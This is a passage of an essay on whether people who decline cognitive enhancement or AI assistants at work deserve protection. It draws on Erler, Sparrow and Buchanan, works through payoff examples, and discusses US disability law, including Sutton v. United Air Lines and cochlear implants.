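There are less drastic ways to reduce the harm. Velleman points out that asking people whether they want an option can be as awkward as offering it, so it is often best not to ask. An employer could follow Brussels, where nobody has to justify using the post, and let staff turn on the AI assistant if they want it, without asking anything of those who don't.

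### Erler's comparison with computers and phones

Erler's reply to the worry about a "new normal" compares enhancement with technology that is already normal. "Neo-Luddites", named after the English textile workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century, reject most modern technology. The comparison goes like this:

1. Neo-Luddites are under heavy pressure to use computers, email and mobile phones, and most of us accept this.
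2. We don't think employers wrong them by turning them away, and we see no need for new anti-discrimination laws to protect them.
3. This attitude is reasonable, because the social benefits of the technology outweigh the badness of the pressure.
4. Enhancement that worked would bring similar benefits.
5. So, other things being equal, indirect pressure to enhance calls for no special protection either.

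Many jobs now require online applications, and people who do without email lose contacts and information, so the pressure is real. It is less certain that most of us accept this pressure, and Erler cites no survey. Since he published the chapter in 2020, Geneva has adopted its right to an offline life and Brussels has required its public bodies to keep offline services, but these measures don't cover private employers. Hardly anyone proposes legally requiring private firms to hire people who refuse to use email, so Erler's second premise is still broadly true of jobs.

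Erler gives the example of an academic who won't use email, applies only on paper and writes his articles on a typewriter, so that a colleague has to convert them. Erler thinks it would be nice of a university to hire him anyway, but not wrong to refuse. Here the employer itself sets the requirement, so the example covers direct as well as indirect pressure.

The weakest support for the argument is that we tolerate the pressure. People tolerated smoky offices for decades, and Erler himself cites later smoking bans as a good precedent for protecting people from unsafe enhancers. Toleration is especially poor evidence when pressure builds slowly, because nobody ever gets to vote on it. Slow pressure also tends to silence the people who would object. Kirkpatrick Sale, one of the best-known Neo-Luddites, sells his books on Amazon and now calls continuing the fight "futile", but giving up doesn't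 show that he has changed his mind.

Erler asks whether our attitude might be mere prejudice, and answers that computers speed up medical research, help doctors diagnose illness and make flying safer. These benefits, not our toleration, support his conclusion. They are large enough that we shouldn't ban computers to spare Neo-Luddites the pressure, but we could still protect Neo-Luddites in other ways.

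The measures Erler considers against indirect coercion are a ban, collective restraint, and taxes or licences that discourage use. All of them reduce other people's use of the technology and so sacrifice some of its benefits, whereas an accommodation does not. A university that hires the man with the typewriter keeps all its computers and loses only the time a colleague spends converting his articles. The university should weigh that time, not the entire value of computing, against his interest in working as he wishes. Erler encourages employers to make such arrangements as gestures of goodwill but denies that they are owed. The benefits of computers can't show that he is right, because the arrangements preserve nearly all of those benefits.

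The German bioethics centre DRZE's *Two-tier society* describes a shorter argument for Erler's conclusion. A liberal society wouldn't force anyone to take enhancing drugs, but it might come to regard the disadvantages of refusing them as self-inflicted and therefore not unjust. The accountant does choose to decline AI, but other people largely determine the consequences. If her firm moves her to work that suits her, she may lose a little income, and if it dismisses her, she may lose her career. The fact that she chose doesn't help decide which of these outcomes she should face.

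Erler's fourth premise is weak for the drugs people can buy today, which improve healthy people's performance only slightly, if at all. He openly assumes that enhancement works. He also concedes that machines, rather than enhanced workers, may deliver many of the benefits, which looks more likely now than when he wrote. The premise is much stronger for AI, although some of its users' gains come at their rivals' expense and add nothing to society's total benefit.

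Erler's demand for consistency also applies to his opponents. Anyone who wants to protect people from having to use AI should either identify a relevant difference between AI and email or protect people who refuse email as well. Kloza and the other advocates of a right not to use the internet are consistent, because they hold that both groups deserve protection.

### When Erler would protect people

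Erler thinks some indirect pressure is harmful. He lists features of an enhancement that would justify protecting people from it, and argues that these features, rather than the pressure itself, explain why the idea of a new normal seems alarming.

Danger to health is the most straightforward objection to this pressure. Chronic use of stimulants such as Adderall can cause addiction, psychosis and heart problems, and Erler thinks it would be wrong to pressure even doctors or air traffic controllers into taking them. If students really needed these drugs to keep up, he would consider banning their non-medical use and testing for them. He is less sure about modafinil, and warns against holding new enhancers to a higher standard than familiar technology such as mobile phones, which people accepted before anyone knew the long-term effects of their radiation.

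If an enhancement drug were dangerous only for a minority, Erler would not ban it. He would give that minority some of the legal protection that disabled people have, perhaps including financial support. He would not extend this to people who could take the drug safely but preferred not to.

Erler's other main concern is drugs that help people adapt to oppressive conditions, and he gives three examples. In the first, a safe mood enhancer leads companies to cut bereavement leave, typically about three days in the United States, because employees no longer need time to recover. In the second, customer-service staff are pressured to take a drug that keeps them agreeable however badly customers insult them. Erler would forbid employers to pressure people, directly or indirectly, in either case, because mourning and self-respect matter too much to trade for productivity.

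In the third case, a pill lets office workers sleep four hours a night and lose interest in friends and family. Some happily work 120 hours a week and win promotion. Their colleagues follow, until 100 hours is normal. Here Erler would rely on a limit on working time, like the European Union's cap of an average 48 hours a week, instead of banning the pill. He might allow exceptions in a few occupations if he could be confident that the long hours wouldn't spread.

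An enhancement can also have bad side effects unrelated to health or working conditions. Erler imagines a drug that sharpens concentration at work but doesn't wear off, so users can't relax in the evening, and a memory enhancer that leaves waiters tormented by things they would rather forget. He would consider discouraging or banning such drugs, but would no longer object if the effects could be switched off after work. He also worries about hackable brain implants, because an intruder might read or alter someone's memories, and he would try to prevent even indirect pressure to get one.

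### Do these exceptions cover AI?

Erler objects to most direct coercion because it violates the right to bodily integrity. Using an AI assistant doesn't affect bodily integrity, so an employer who requires AI is in much the same position as one who requires email. In practice, his view gives people who decline a pill more protection than people who decline AI, although far more people are under pressure to use AI. Hacking is also less dangerous with an AI assistant, because someone who breaks into its records may learn a great deal about a worker but can't rewrite her memories.

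AI could encourage oppressive working conditions even if it didn't make anyone want to work longer. Suppose the heaviest users do save nearly nine hours a week, as they told Writer, and employers raise their targets to match. Someone without AI would then need about 49 hours to do what a user does in 40. She could keep up only by giving up her evenings, and in the European Union she would exceed the 48-hour limit on average weekly hours. That limit would protect her from exhaustion, but she would still fall behind.

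In the customer-service example, a company might spare its staff by letting a chatbot take the most abusive calls. Or it might give them an assistant that suggests a friendly reply to every insult and reports anyone who doesn't use its replies. Erler's objection to the agreeableness drug would apply almost unchanged to the second policy.

Loss of skill is the exception most likely to cover ordinary uses of AI. Like Erler's side effects beyond health, it can harm people's interests without making them ill, and he briefly mentions a fear that computers weaken memory and concentration. The experiments on Turkish students and on Shen and Tamkin's programmers tested how well people learn something new with AI. They did not test whether experienced workers, such as accountants, lose skills they already have, so how much skill people lose on the job remains an open question.

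Even if employees lose some skills by using AI, the loss may not matter. Few people regret that calculators made them worse at long division, and an employer could say the same about drafting letters. The loss is more serious when people need the skill to check the AI's work, or when it would help them find another job. The employer gets most of the benefit of faster work, while the employee bears most of the harm from the lost skill, especially if she is later dismissed.

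Erler's point about switching off side effects suggests a partial remedy. The hint-giving chatbot in the Turkish experiment didn't lower exam scores, so some of the harm depends on the tool's design. An employer could also set aside time for unaided work. Without such measures, an accountant who gives in to the pressure may, after some years, lose the skills to work without the assistant. Even if firms that don't use AI were still hiring, she couldn't work for them, so the pressure on her would no longer be conditional.

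## When does one person's enhancement make another worse off?

An accountant who declines AI may lose nothing when a colleague starts using it. She may even gain if the colleague now has time to help her. But if they want the same promotion, the colleague's faster work counts against her. Erler defends the pressure to keep up by citing technology's benefits to society, so it matters how much of a user's gain is a new benefit and how much comes at someone else's expense.

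A positional good is one whose value to a person depends on having more of it than others. Rank on a hiring list is the clearest case, because nobody can move up unless somebody else moves down. Many other goods are partly positional. Freiman (2013), in *Priority and position*, gives education and wealth as examples, since how much you have compared with others may affect your job prospects, self-respect and whether you feel included in society. Taking some of a positional good away from one person can help another who receives nothing. Duke's rule against study drugs helps abstainers in this way.

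Cognitive enhancement is rarely a purely positional good. *Enhancement and Cheating* (2008) points out that enhancement may help surgeons, pilots and scientists do their jobs better, and may help students with the parts of education that aren't competitive. Patients benefit from a surgeon's concentration even if every other surgeon concentrates equally well.

### Ten applicants for five posts

Suppose ten equally good applicants compete for five posts, each worth 100 to the person who gets it. A drug lets anyone who takes it outrank anyone who doesn't, but its price and side effects leave each user worse off by 10. If nobody takes it, each applicant has an even chance of a post and expects 50 on average. If all ten take it, their chances are the same but each expects only 40. If only one applicant takes it, that person is sure of a post and ends up with 90, while an applicant who declines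 when the other nine take it gets no post and ends up with 0.

The table shows what one applicant can expect, to the nearest whole number, depending on how many of the nine rivals take the drug.

| Rivals who take the drug | Applicant takes it | Applicant declines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 50 |
| 2 | 90 | 38 |
| 4 | 90 | 17 |
| 5 | 73 | 0 |
| 7 | 53 | 0 |
| 9 | 40 | 0 |

With four rivals on the drug, for example, a decliner competes with five other non-users for the one remaining post. Taking the drug is better in every row, by at least 40, so each applicant has reason to take it whatever the others do. All ten then end up with 40, when they would have had 50 if nobody had taken it. This is a collective action problem, in which each person chooses sensibly and everyone ends up worse off.

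Now suppose that one of the ten objects to the drug on grounds of conscience, or fears for her health, so strongly that she counts taking it as a loss of 80. If she joined her nine rivals in using it, her expected payoff would be 50 minus 80, or −30, so she declines and her expected payoff falls from 50 to 0. The nine users each have a five-in-nine chance of a post and an expected payoff of about 46, which is less than the 50 they had before the drug existed but more than the 40 they would have if she took it too.

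Today's drugs are much weaker than the one in the original example. Suppose a drug adds 0.21 standard deviations to an applicant's score, the average effect that Roberts and colleagues found for methylphenidate in laboratory tests, and that scores follow a normal curve. A lone user's chance of a post would rise from 50% to about 58%, a gain worth 8, which is less than the cost of 10. A lone decliner's chance would fall from 50% to about 42%, not to 0. The original example fits AI better, at least for work in which AI users get far more done.

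### When use creates new value

So far the drug has only changed who gets the five posts. Suppose it also makes people better at the job and raises the value of each post to 130. The nine users now expect about 62 each after paying for the drug, up from 50 at the start, for a combined gain of 110. The tenth applicant still declines, because an even chance of 130 is worth 65 and the drug would cost her 80. She loses 50. The users could pay her 50, less than 6 each, and keep a combined gain of 60.

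Nothing makes the users compensate her. The change still passes what economists call the Kaldor–Hicks test, which requires only that the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Some gains fail this test. If each post were worth between 108 and 118, the users would gain, but not enough to make up her loss.

The example also assumes that the people hired keep the extra value. If the firm keeps it and the posts are still worth 100 to the people who fill them, the firm gains 150 and the users are back at about 46 each. Only the firm then has a gain from which to compensate her.

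The philosopher Allen Buchanan argues that much enhancement will create new value. Jefferson, Douglas and colleagues explain in *Enhancement and Civic Virtue* that he criticises the usual assumption that enhancement mainly benefits the people enhanced, often by helping them beat someone else. They compare enhancement with education. A qualification that only helps one applicant beat another adds nothing overall, but educated workers can also make their colleagues more productive or develop new medicines.

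Decliners share in some of these benefits. An accountant who refuses AI can still take a medicine that scientists discovered with its help. In the example, the applicant who declines would be no worse off if other people's enhancement brought her benefits worth 50 elsewhere in her life. The extra value from one set of jobs is unlikely to bring her that much, but she might also gain from enhanced doctors, engineers and teachers. Over a lifetime, these gains could outweigh a lost promotion, though they would have to be very large to make up for a lost career.

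In *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015) doubts that such benefits would be enough. He argues that once people's basic needs are met, they care at least as much about their position relative to others as about how much they have. He admits that the evidence on income and happiness is disputed.

### The inequality objection

Critics often argue that governments should prohibit enhancement because it would widen existing inequalities, and inequality harms society. The rich would buy the best enhancers, use them to earn more, and spend the extra money on the next ones.

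Defenders of enhancement reply that a modafinil pill costs about as much as a day's good coffee and may do more for people who start from a lower level, which would narrow the gap between users. They also argue that inequality must be weighed against benefits, such as an enhanced scientist finding a cure for a disease. A ban, they add, could create a black market where only the rich could afford the higher prices. The evidence that the drugs help weaker performers catch up is mixed. In Bowman and colleagues' knapsack experiment, the drugs narrowed the gap partly by making the better performers worse. Swindells agrees that prohibition wouldn't work but thinks a free market could raise inequality beyond acceptable levels, and wants governments to fund and regulate enhancement.

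This dispute is mostly about access. The Hastings Center's *Cognition Enhancement and Technological Unemployment* reports that several philosophers, including Buchanan, think cognitive enhancement wouldn't make injustice worse if it were cheap and available to everyone. Making it so would help people who can't afford it but make things harder for people who refuse it. In the example, a decliner expects 17 if only four rivals can afford the drug, but she gets 0 if the government makes it free and all nine take it.

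The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) describes how the International Olympic Committee dealt with unequal access to a fast new swimsuit at the Sydney Olympics by providing it to every team. A swimmer from a poor country could then compete on equal terms. But a swimmer who wouldn't wear the suit because they thought it spoiled the sport now faced faster competitors.

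### Network effects

A technology has network effects if it becomes more useful to each person as more people use it. In an interview quoted in The Dish's *Enhancing The World* (2012), Buchanan says that a computer is valuable partly because hundreds of millions of other people have one. He says literacy is similar, since the only person who could read would have some advantages but would live in a much poorer world. He expects some enhancements to work like this, so that users gain from each other's enhancement instead of losing those gains to competition.

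In a review of Buchanan's book *Beyond Humanity?*, Spiekermann (2011) says it is an open question which enhancements will have network effects, and points out that these effects can hurt people who refuse enhancement. He imagines a drug with side effects that improves thinking and works best if everyone takes it. A minority who declined it for fear of the side effects would face serious disadvantages, and others might take it only because of the pressure.

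Network effects, unlike a contest for jobs, can hurt someone who declines enhancement or AI even if nobody is competing with her. Suppose an accountant who doesn't use AI gets a two-page note from each of nine colleagues every week. Then the colleagues start using AI to write 20-page reports, because everyone else's assistant can summarise them. The accountant now has to read 180 pages a week instead of 18. Her colleagues might be happy for her to do well, but they have stopped producing documents that a person can easily read unaided.

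Sparrow describes how this kind of pressure builds up with computers. Colleagues send documents that open only in the latest version of Word, which needs a new operating system, which needs a faster machine. People can end up replacing a computer that still does everything they want. He also notes that a technology can become obsolete just because other people stop using it. Someone who prefers to deal with a bank by post can't do so once the bank stops answering letters.

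It is often easier to protect people from network effects than from competition. The accountant's colleagues could put a two-page summary at the front of each report with almost no effort. But if ten people apply for five posts, giving her one means that another applicant misses out.

### Enhancements that go out of date

People who accept enhancement can also fall behind. Sparrow asks what would happen if enhancements improved as fast as phones but people couldn't update the ones they had. Parents can select or edit an embryo only once. Brain implants might work only if surgeons put them in during childhood, while the brain can still learn to use them. Scar tissue from an old implant might also rule out a better one. People would then be at their peak relative to others for two or three years in their early twenties, rather than 20 or 30 years as now. After that, each younger group would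 outcompete them.

Sparrow calls this an "enhanced rat race". As with the ten applicants, it could be rational for each person to get enhanced and also to wish that nobody could. The effect doesn't depend on why people get enhanced, because even someone who wanted a better memory for its own sake would have to compete with younger people whose memories were better.

People who decline an enhancement can be better off than those who use it. Sparrow imagines someone who never learned to read because an implant gave them direct access to the internet. If the manufacturer goes out of business and nobody makes the batteries any more, that person may be much worse off than someone who never had the implant.

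Sparrow's argument depends on rapid progress, which *Rational Freedom and Six Mistakes of a Bioconservative* calls speculation. But in *Yesterday's Child*, Sparrow (2019) argues that gene editing is so far from enhancing anyone that the debate is worth having only if the technology will improve rapidly, and that rapid improvement brings obsolescence. He accepts that people may be willing to put up with obsolescence if enhancement advances as slowly as psychiatry has. Today's stimulants come from psychiatry and are decades old, so the rat race he describes is a problem for possible future implants and gene editing, not for current pills.

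AI assistants improve quickly, but someone who starts using them in 2027 will get the same model as someone who has used them every day since 2023, and won't have to unlearn habits suited to older models. An accountant who declines AI for a few years can therefore change her mind fairly easily, though she may not be able to recover the promotions she missed.

### If AI needs no human help

Danaher, in *Embracing Human Obsolescence*, replies to Sparrow that AI and robots threaten to make people obsolete much sooner than gene editing does. He also thinks enhancement is unlikely to keep people competitive with machines, because it is still basic and isn't improving quickly. If he is right, a pill may help someone beat another applicant, but not an AI system that can do the whole job.

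The gap between users and decliners matters for employment only while people can still add something to what AI does alone. Suppose an accountant's unaided work scores 10 for quality, and a colleague who corrects an AI system's drafts scores 20. If the AI alone scores 5, clients have reason to pay either of them. If it improves to 15, they have reason to pay only the colleague, whose corrections still improve the work. Once it reaches 25, and the colleague's changes only make the work worse, they have no reason to pay either. Decliners therefore lose their jobs first, and they are at the greatest disadvantage between then and when users lose theirs.

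If AI filled all five posts in the earlier example, nobody would have reason to pay 10 for the drug, so the pressure to take it would disappear. The applicant who objected to the drug would still get 0, as would the other nine. She would no longer need protection from their choices, but all ten would need another source of income.

Full automation might not go that far. Even if AI did everything better than people, firms might still hire people for some tasks if computing power were scarce. Some customers would also pay for a human because they prefer one. Computers have beaten the best chess players since the late 1990s, yet people still watch humans play, and getting help from a computer during a game is cheating. Even so, a professional player who declined to use AI would be at a serious disadvantage, because professionals train and prepare with chess programs.

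Danaher hopes that people who are no longer needed for work can build good lives around relationships, personal fulfilment and play. They would need a share of the wealth AI produces to do this. An equal payment to all ten applicants would put users and decliners in the same position, as long as people could claim it without using AI.

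## Could people without enhancements come to count as disabled?

An accountant who declines AI may be as good at her job in 2027 as she was in 2021 and still be unable to get hired, because firms now assume that everyone works with an AI assistant. Many disabled people have described a similar experience for decades, saying that stairs, small print and inflexible managers shut them out more than their bodies do. If they are right, someone could become disabled without any change in their body, and disability law might show how to protect people who decline enhancement or AI.

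In 1976 a British group called the Union of the Physically Impaired Against Segregation distinguished impairment from disability. An impairment is a feature of someone's body or mind, such as paralysed legs. A disability is the exclusion that society adds, for example by building a library with steps and no ramp. The sociologist Mike Oliver later called this view the social model of disability. Adding a ramp would let a wheelchair user into the library without changing her impairment.

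Versions of the social model that attribute disability entirely to society are hard to defend. Tom Shakespeare, a disabled sociologist, has objected that ramps do not take away pain or exhaustion. The argument that unenhanced people could come to count as disabled needs only the weaker claim that disability arises largely from how society is arranged.

### How rising demands can disable people

Allen Buchanan applied a similar idea to enhancement in *From Chance to Choice* (2000), written with Dan Brock, Norman Daniels and Daniel Wikler. He uses the term "dominant cooperative scheme" for the shared way a society works and trades. On his account, people are disabled when their abilities don't match what the scheme demands, so a society that raises its demands can disable people whose bodies have not changed.

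Literacy is the clearest example. In 1840 about a third of grooms and half of brides in England and Wales signed the marriage register with a mark instead of a name. A farm labourer who couldn't read could still plough, trade at market and bring up children much as his literate neighbours did. Today he would struggle to apply for a job, read a medicine label or follow messages from his child's school. Dyslexia, which makes reading difficult, would hardly have been noticed in a village where few people read.

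Society can close such a gap by changing people or by changing what it asks of them. With literacy it mostly changed people, by sending every child to school. It also made some concessions to those who still couldn't read. Since 1982, US law has let voters who cannot read or write bring a helper into the polling booth, whether or not they could have learned.

The history of literacy gives little support for holding back a technology to protect people who decline it, since hardly anyone thinks society should have held back printing to spare people who didn't read. It gives more support for accommodating them, because societies that came to depend on reading still found ways to let non-readers vote. Reading also differs from AI in ways that matter to someone deciding whether to accept AI. Schools teach reading for free, reading a letter doesn't send its contents to a company, and no supplier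 can withdraw the ability to read or raise its price.

Buchanan compares the choice of a scheme to a family choosing a card game. Bridge may be more rewarding for the adults, but young children can't play it, and a simpler game would include them. He thinks people who might be left out have a legitimate interest in inclusion, and people who can meet higher demands have a legitimate interest in the most productive scheme available to them. Neither interest automatically takes priority. Because the choice determines who can take part, Buchanan treats it as a matter of justice.

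Suppose 100 people can organise their work in two ways. In the first, everyone takes part and each person produces 100, for a total of 10,000. The second depends on AI. The 90 people who use it produce 120 each and the ten who don't produce 20 each, for a total of 11,000. The 90 could give the ten 80 each and still have about 111 each, so nobody would be poorer than under the first. But the ten would then live mostly on other people's payments, which doesn't satisfy their interest in inclusion. If the 90 instead spent 400 in total on adapting the work so that the ten could produce 80 each, the total would be 11,200 after that expense, more than either way yields without adaptation.

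Adaptation won't always raise total output. If it cost 700, the total would be 10,900, slightly less than the AI scheme yields without adaptation, and the group would have to decide how much output it would give up to include ten people.

Gregor Wolbring, a scholar at the University of Calgary who was born without legs, argues that every society values some abilities over others. He calls this favouritism "ableism" and sees prejudice against disabled people as one result of it. A society that prizes productivity and competitiveness will expect greater abilities of people as technology makes them possible. Wolbring predicts a new group, the "techno-poor disabled", whose bodies would once have counted as normal but who lack the enhancements that others have come to expect.

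Unlike decliners, the techno-poor can't get the technology, so subsidies would help them but increase the pressure on people who refuse it.

Wolbring has also written about the sprinter Oscar Pistorius, who ran on carbon-fibre blades. In January 2008 the world athletics federation barred him from able-bodied competition because it believed the blades gave him an advantage, and a sports court overturned the ban that May. For most of history, officials would have assumed that a runner without feet was at a disadvantage. If blades ever became clearly better than legs and competitions allowed them, sprinters with ordinary legs would be at a disadvantage instead.

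### Are disability advocates and critics of enhancement on the same side?

The philosopher Linda Barclay doubts that disability advocates and people who want to protect decliners make good allies, even though both object to pressure to change one's body to suit an employer. Her chapter "A Natural Alliance against a Common Foe?" (2016) argues that many opponents of enhancement rely on an idea of normal human functioning that defenders of the social model of disability reject. For example, an opponent might say that medicine should restore people to normal and go no further. Defenders of the social model can't easily accept this view, because it treats the normal body as the standard and the disabled body as a problem for medicine to fix.

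Under a strict rule that medicine may only restore normal functioning, an electric wheelchair that goes faster than most people walk would be suspect. Defenders of the social model have no reason to object to the wheelchair. They would judge a stimulant by whether it helps the user and whether others demand that the user take it.

Transhumanists, who want technology to take people beyond ordinary human limits, draw the opposite conclusion. The sociologist James Hughes argues that disabled people are already the pioneers of transhumanism. Those in rich countries, he says, depend on technology such as wheelchairs, prosthetic limbs and computer interfaces more than any humans before them, and they insist on their right to it. In his view, disability advocates and transhumanists both want control over their own bodies.

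Hughes is right that many disabled people want better technology sooner. But control over one's body includes the right to leave it as it is, and a movement that considers enhanced bodies better may not respect that choice for long. Wolbring makes a sharper objection. He thinks transhumanism judges every human body to be defective, as disabled people's bodies have been judged, and that disabled people have fought this judgement.

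Chaproniere has tried to reconcile enhancement with disability justice. Any reconciliation has to let people use technology without making their place in society depend on it. A prosthetic leg can meet that condition if buildings still have ramps, because the wearer benefits and someone who prefers a wheelchair can still get in. The condition is not met if a building's owner removes the ramp because everyone could now have a prosthetic leg. By the same reasoning, an AI assistant that summarises long reports is compatible with disability justice as long as people who don't use it can still get a readable document.

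Disabled people's arguments entered this debate late. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Justice* notes that theorists of justice long treated disability as a convenient example of disadvantage and have only recently begun to take disabled scholars and activists seriously.

### Sutton v. United Air Lines

US disability law has had to address what an employer owes to someone who could reduce an impairment but doesn't. The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) of 1990 forbids employers with 15 or more staff from discriminating against qualified people with disabilities. It also requires them to provide accommodations, such as a sign language interpreter, unless these would cause undue hardship, meaning significant difficulty or expense. The Act's term for treatments and devices that reduce the effect of an impairment, such as medication, hearing aids and prosthetic limbs,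 is "mitigating measures".

The first major dispute concerned people who did use a corrective device. Karen Sutton and Kimberly Hinton, twin sisters with severe short sight, applied to United Air Lines in 1992 to become pilots. With glasses they had perfect vision. Without them, each had at best 20/200 vision, meaning she had to stand 20 feet from something most people can make out at 200 feet. United ended their interviews because it required at least 20/100 vision without glasses. The sisters sued under the ADA.

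In *Sutton v. United Air Lines, Inc.* (1999), the US Supreme Court ruled seven to two that two severely nearsighted sisters, whom United had rejected as pilots, weren't disabled under the Americans with Disabilities Act, because courts should judge people with their glasses on. The Act covered an impairment that "substantially limits" someone, in the present tense, and the sisters' glasses removed any such limit. Congress had also counted 43 million disabled Americans when it passed the Act, whereas more than 160 million would qualify if courts ignored every correction. Justice John Paul Stevens, joined by Justice Stephen Breyer, dissented. He agreed that Congress hadn't meant to make United hire unsafe pilots, but he thought the Act should protect people according to their condition before correction.

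The court denied the sisters protection because of their corrected eyesight, even though United had turned them away because of their uncorrected eyesight. Lower courts applied the same reasoning to more serious conditions. The *Appendix to 29 CFR Part 1630*, guidance from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the ADA at work, lists several examples. One court denied protection to a man fired for clinical depression, on the grounds that he had managed it successfully with medication for 15 years. Another ruled the same way about a worker with a hearing aid.

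*Sutton* gave people a legal reason to refuse treatment, because a worker who took medicine risked losing the law's protection, while one who refused it could still claim to be substantially limited.

### What Congress changed in 2008

Congress rejected this approach in the *ADA Amendments Act of 2008*. Courts must now judge an impairment as it would be without medication, hearing aids, cochlear implants, assistive technology or learned habits that compensate for it. They can still count a measure's harmful side effects. The one exception is ordinary glasses and contact lenses, which courts do consider, so Sutton and Hinton would still not count as disabled.

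Under the ADA, an employer may not use a standard based on uncorrected vision unless it shows that the standard is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The EEOC's *Regulations to Implement the Equal Employment Provisions of the Americans with Disabilities Act* let people without a disability challenge such a standard if it adversely affects them. This is a rare case in which American disability law makes an employer justify an ability requirement to someone who isn't disabled. The ADA has no similar rule for requirements to use AI, but a legislature could write one.

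According to the EEOC, declining a mitigating measure, such as a hearing aid, does not affect whether someone has a disability. The EEOC's *Questions and Answers on the Final Rule Implementing the ADA Amendments Act* adds that an employer cannot require anyone to use one. Someone with severe hearing loss therefore counts as disabled under the ADA whether or not she wears hearing aids.

The accommodation an employer must provide can depend on whether a worker uses a device or treatment for her disability. An employer owes no accommodation to someone whose device removes the need for one without causing other problems. A worker who doesn't wear her hearing aids may need captions in meetings. Treatment can also create needs, such as breaks for a person with diabetes to take insulin or different hours for someone on dialysis.

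### Should people have to reduce their own disabilities?

Some scholars think this is too generous. *Mitigation and the Americans with Disabilities Act* (Hasday, 2004) starts with a job applicant whose corneal disease has badly damaged his sight. His doctors recommend a transplant, but he fears complications and asks the employer to buy special equipment instead. The employer asks why it should pay for something that surgery could make unnecessary.

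When Hasday wrote, the few courts that had considered a duty to mitigate disagreed. Some looked only at treatment the worker had actually undergone. One reduced a worker's damages for failing to mitigate but let the claim go ahead. Others found a duty, and most of these seemed to think it applied whenever mitigation was possible. In *Tangires v. Johns Hopkins Hospital* (2000), for example, a federal court in Maryland ruled against a woman with severe asthma who had declined the steroids her doctors recommended.

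Hasday rejects both extremes. She would require people who seek the Act's protection at work to use a measure that could reduce their need for accommodation only if a reasonable person in the same situation would use it. This test would be hard to apply even to the man with damaged corneas. In the medical studies she cites, transplants succeed in 93–96% of cases, but recovery can take six months and about half of patients may still need contact lenses. Reasonable people would disagree about whether to have the operation or use a large monitor instead.

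Hasday describes four reasons why people don't mitigate their disabilities. They may fear risks or side effects, which for some treatments include seizures, liver damage and death. They may be unable or unwilling to give up smoking, stop drinking or lose weight. Some can't afford treatment, and others, most prominently Deaf people, regard the disability as part of who they are. Her test asks what a reasonable person would do, which works well for risk, because reasonable people weigh risks, but badly for identity. A judge applying it to deafness will probably imagine a hearing person who has just lost their hearing and would want it back.

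Jeannette Cox, a law professor, took the other side in a 2009 article on corrective surgery and the ADA, defending protection for people who could have surgery but choose not to. She argues that the Act is meant to make employers adapt to the people they have, and that a duty to have surgery would shift the work of adapting back to disabled people. It would also require judges to review intimate medical decisions in cases meant to be about an employer's conduct.

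A duty to mitigate would spare employers from paying indefinitely to accommodate a problem that a cheap, safe pill would fix. But the undue hardship defense already limits what employers must pay. The regulation also says that disabled people need not accept any accommodation they don't want. The EEOC's position leaves little room for a general duty to mitigate, although its guidance doesn't bind the courts and the 2008 amendments don't mention such a duty.

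### The job still has to be done safely

A person who refuses a device keeps the law's protection but isn't guaranteed the job. They must still be able to perform its essential functions, meaning its fundamental duties, with or without an accommodation. If they can't perform those duties without an accommodation and they reject it, the law no longer considers them qualified.

An employer can also exclude someone who poses a direct threat, which the EEOC defines as a significant risk of substantial harm that no reasonable accommodation can eliminate or reduce. The employer has to assess the individual using current medical knowledge or other objective evidence, not general unease about a diagnosis. It has to consider how long the risk would last, how severe the harm could be, how likely it is and how soon it might happen.

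The EEOC's *Hearing Disabilities in the Workplace and the Americans with Disabilities Act* describes a school district that refuses to hire a woman with a hearing disability as a bus driver because it fears she couldn't monitor the children. She has a clean driving record and has driven elderly patients in a van. An extra mirror would let her watch the whole bus, so the district can't show that she is a direct threat. In another example, a woman whose hearing has improved with a cochlear implant applies to drive large trucks. Federal hearing standards cover those trucks, and she can't have the job without an exemption. For smaller trucks, which the standards don't cover, the employer would have to prove that she is a direct threat.

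Seizure medication is a harder case, because skipping a dose can put other people at risk. Kristoffer Gauthier, who worked on the production floor of a Michigan paper mill, had a seizure at work in November 2012. His neurologist cleared him to return that December, but according to the EEOC (2016) his employer, Neenah Paper, kept him out until July 2013. It then let him back only if he took his medication at work in front of the plant nurse or a designated co-worker. The EEOC sued, and Neenah paid $33,000 to settle.

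The settlement leaves the main question open, since no court ruled on it. While the case was pending, the law firm AALRR pointed out that the EEOC's complaint didn't make clear whether the agency objected to the medication requirement or only to the supervision. In an earlier letter about mental illness, the EEOC had advised that the employee should decide whether to take medication, but that the employer could act if refusing it left the employee unqualified or made them a direct threat. So a manager may bar an employee who might have a seizure from operating a machine, but may not order them to take medication.

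The two instructions can have the same effect on the worker, but the second requires the employer to produce evidence of danger and leaves the worker other ways to comply, such as moving to a vacant job away from the machine. An unimpaired accountant whose firm demands that she use an AI assistant has no right to such evidence or alternatives.

### Deaf people and cochlear implants

Deaf people have been refusing a corrective technology, the cochlear implant, for longer than any other group in this debate. US regulators approved the device, which stimulates the hearing nerve directly, for adults in 1984 and for children in 1990. Many people who write "Deaf" with a capital D belong to a community with its own sign language and customs, and don't think of themselves as lacking anything. Hasday quotes a president of the National Association of the Deaf who said in 1993 that she was happy as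 she was and didn't want anyone to "fix" her.

In 1991 the association condemned the approval of implants for children. In 2000 it accepted implants as one option among several. By the end of 2019, about 118,000 adults and 65,000 children in the United States had received them.

Deaf people who refuse implants keep the same protection under American law. The EEOC says deaf people should easily qualify as disabled. An employer can't ask job applicants whether they have an implant or a hearing aid. If a Deaf applicant requests an interpreter for an interview, the employer must provide one unless this would cause undue hardship. The employer also can't cancel the interview because it expects to need a full-time interpreter later.

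Bonnie Poitras Tucker, a deaf law professor, objected to this arrangement in 1998. She accepted that Deaf people may refuse implants for themselves, but argued that they shouldn't then expect society to pay for the consequences of what had become an "elective disability". In effect, she argued that employers shouldn't have to pay for interpreters for people who could choose to hear but don't.

Tucker's argument would apply directly to people who decline AI, since they have plainly chosen their situation. It applies less well to many Deaf adults. A cochlear implant doesn't restore ordinary hearing, and adults who were born deaf and get one late in life often learn to understand little speech from it. They would still need an interpreter after the surgery. Her argument is strongest for people who would benefit greatly from an implant at little risk, but an employer has no good way to identify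 them without prying into their medical records.

Deaf individuals who decline cochlear implants have been protected reasonably well. Employers have paid for interpreters for decades without any legal test of whether the worker could have had surgery. The Deaf community as a whole has been less secure. More than nine in ten deaf American children have hearing parents, who usually don't sign and often choose implants. When fewer people learn sign language, it becomes less useful to everyone who signs. Local Deaf schools can also close for lack of pupils, which workplace accommodations don't prevent.

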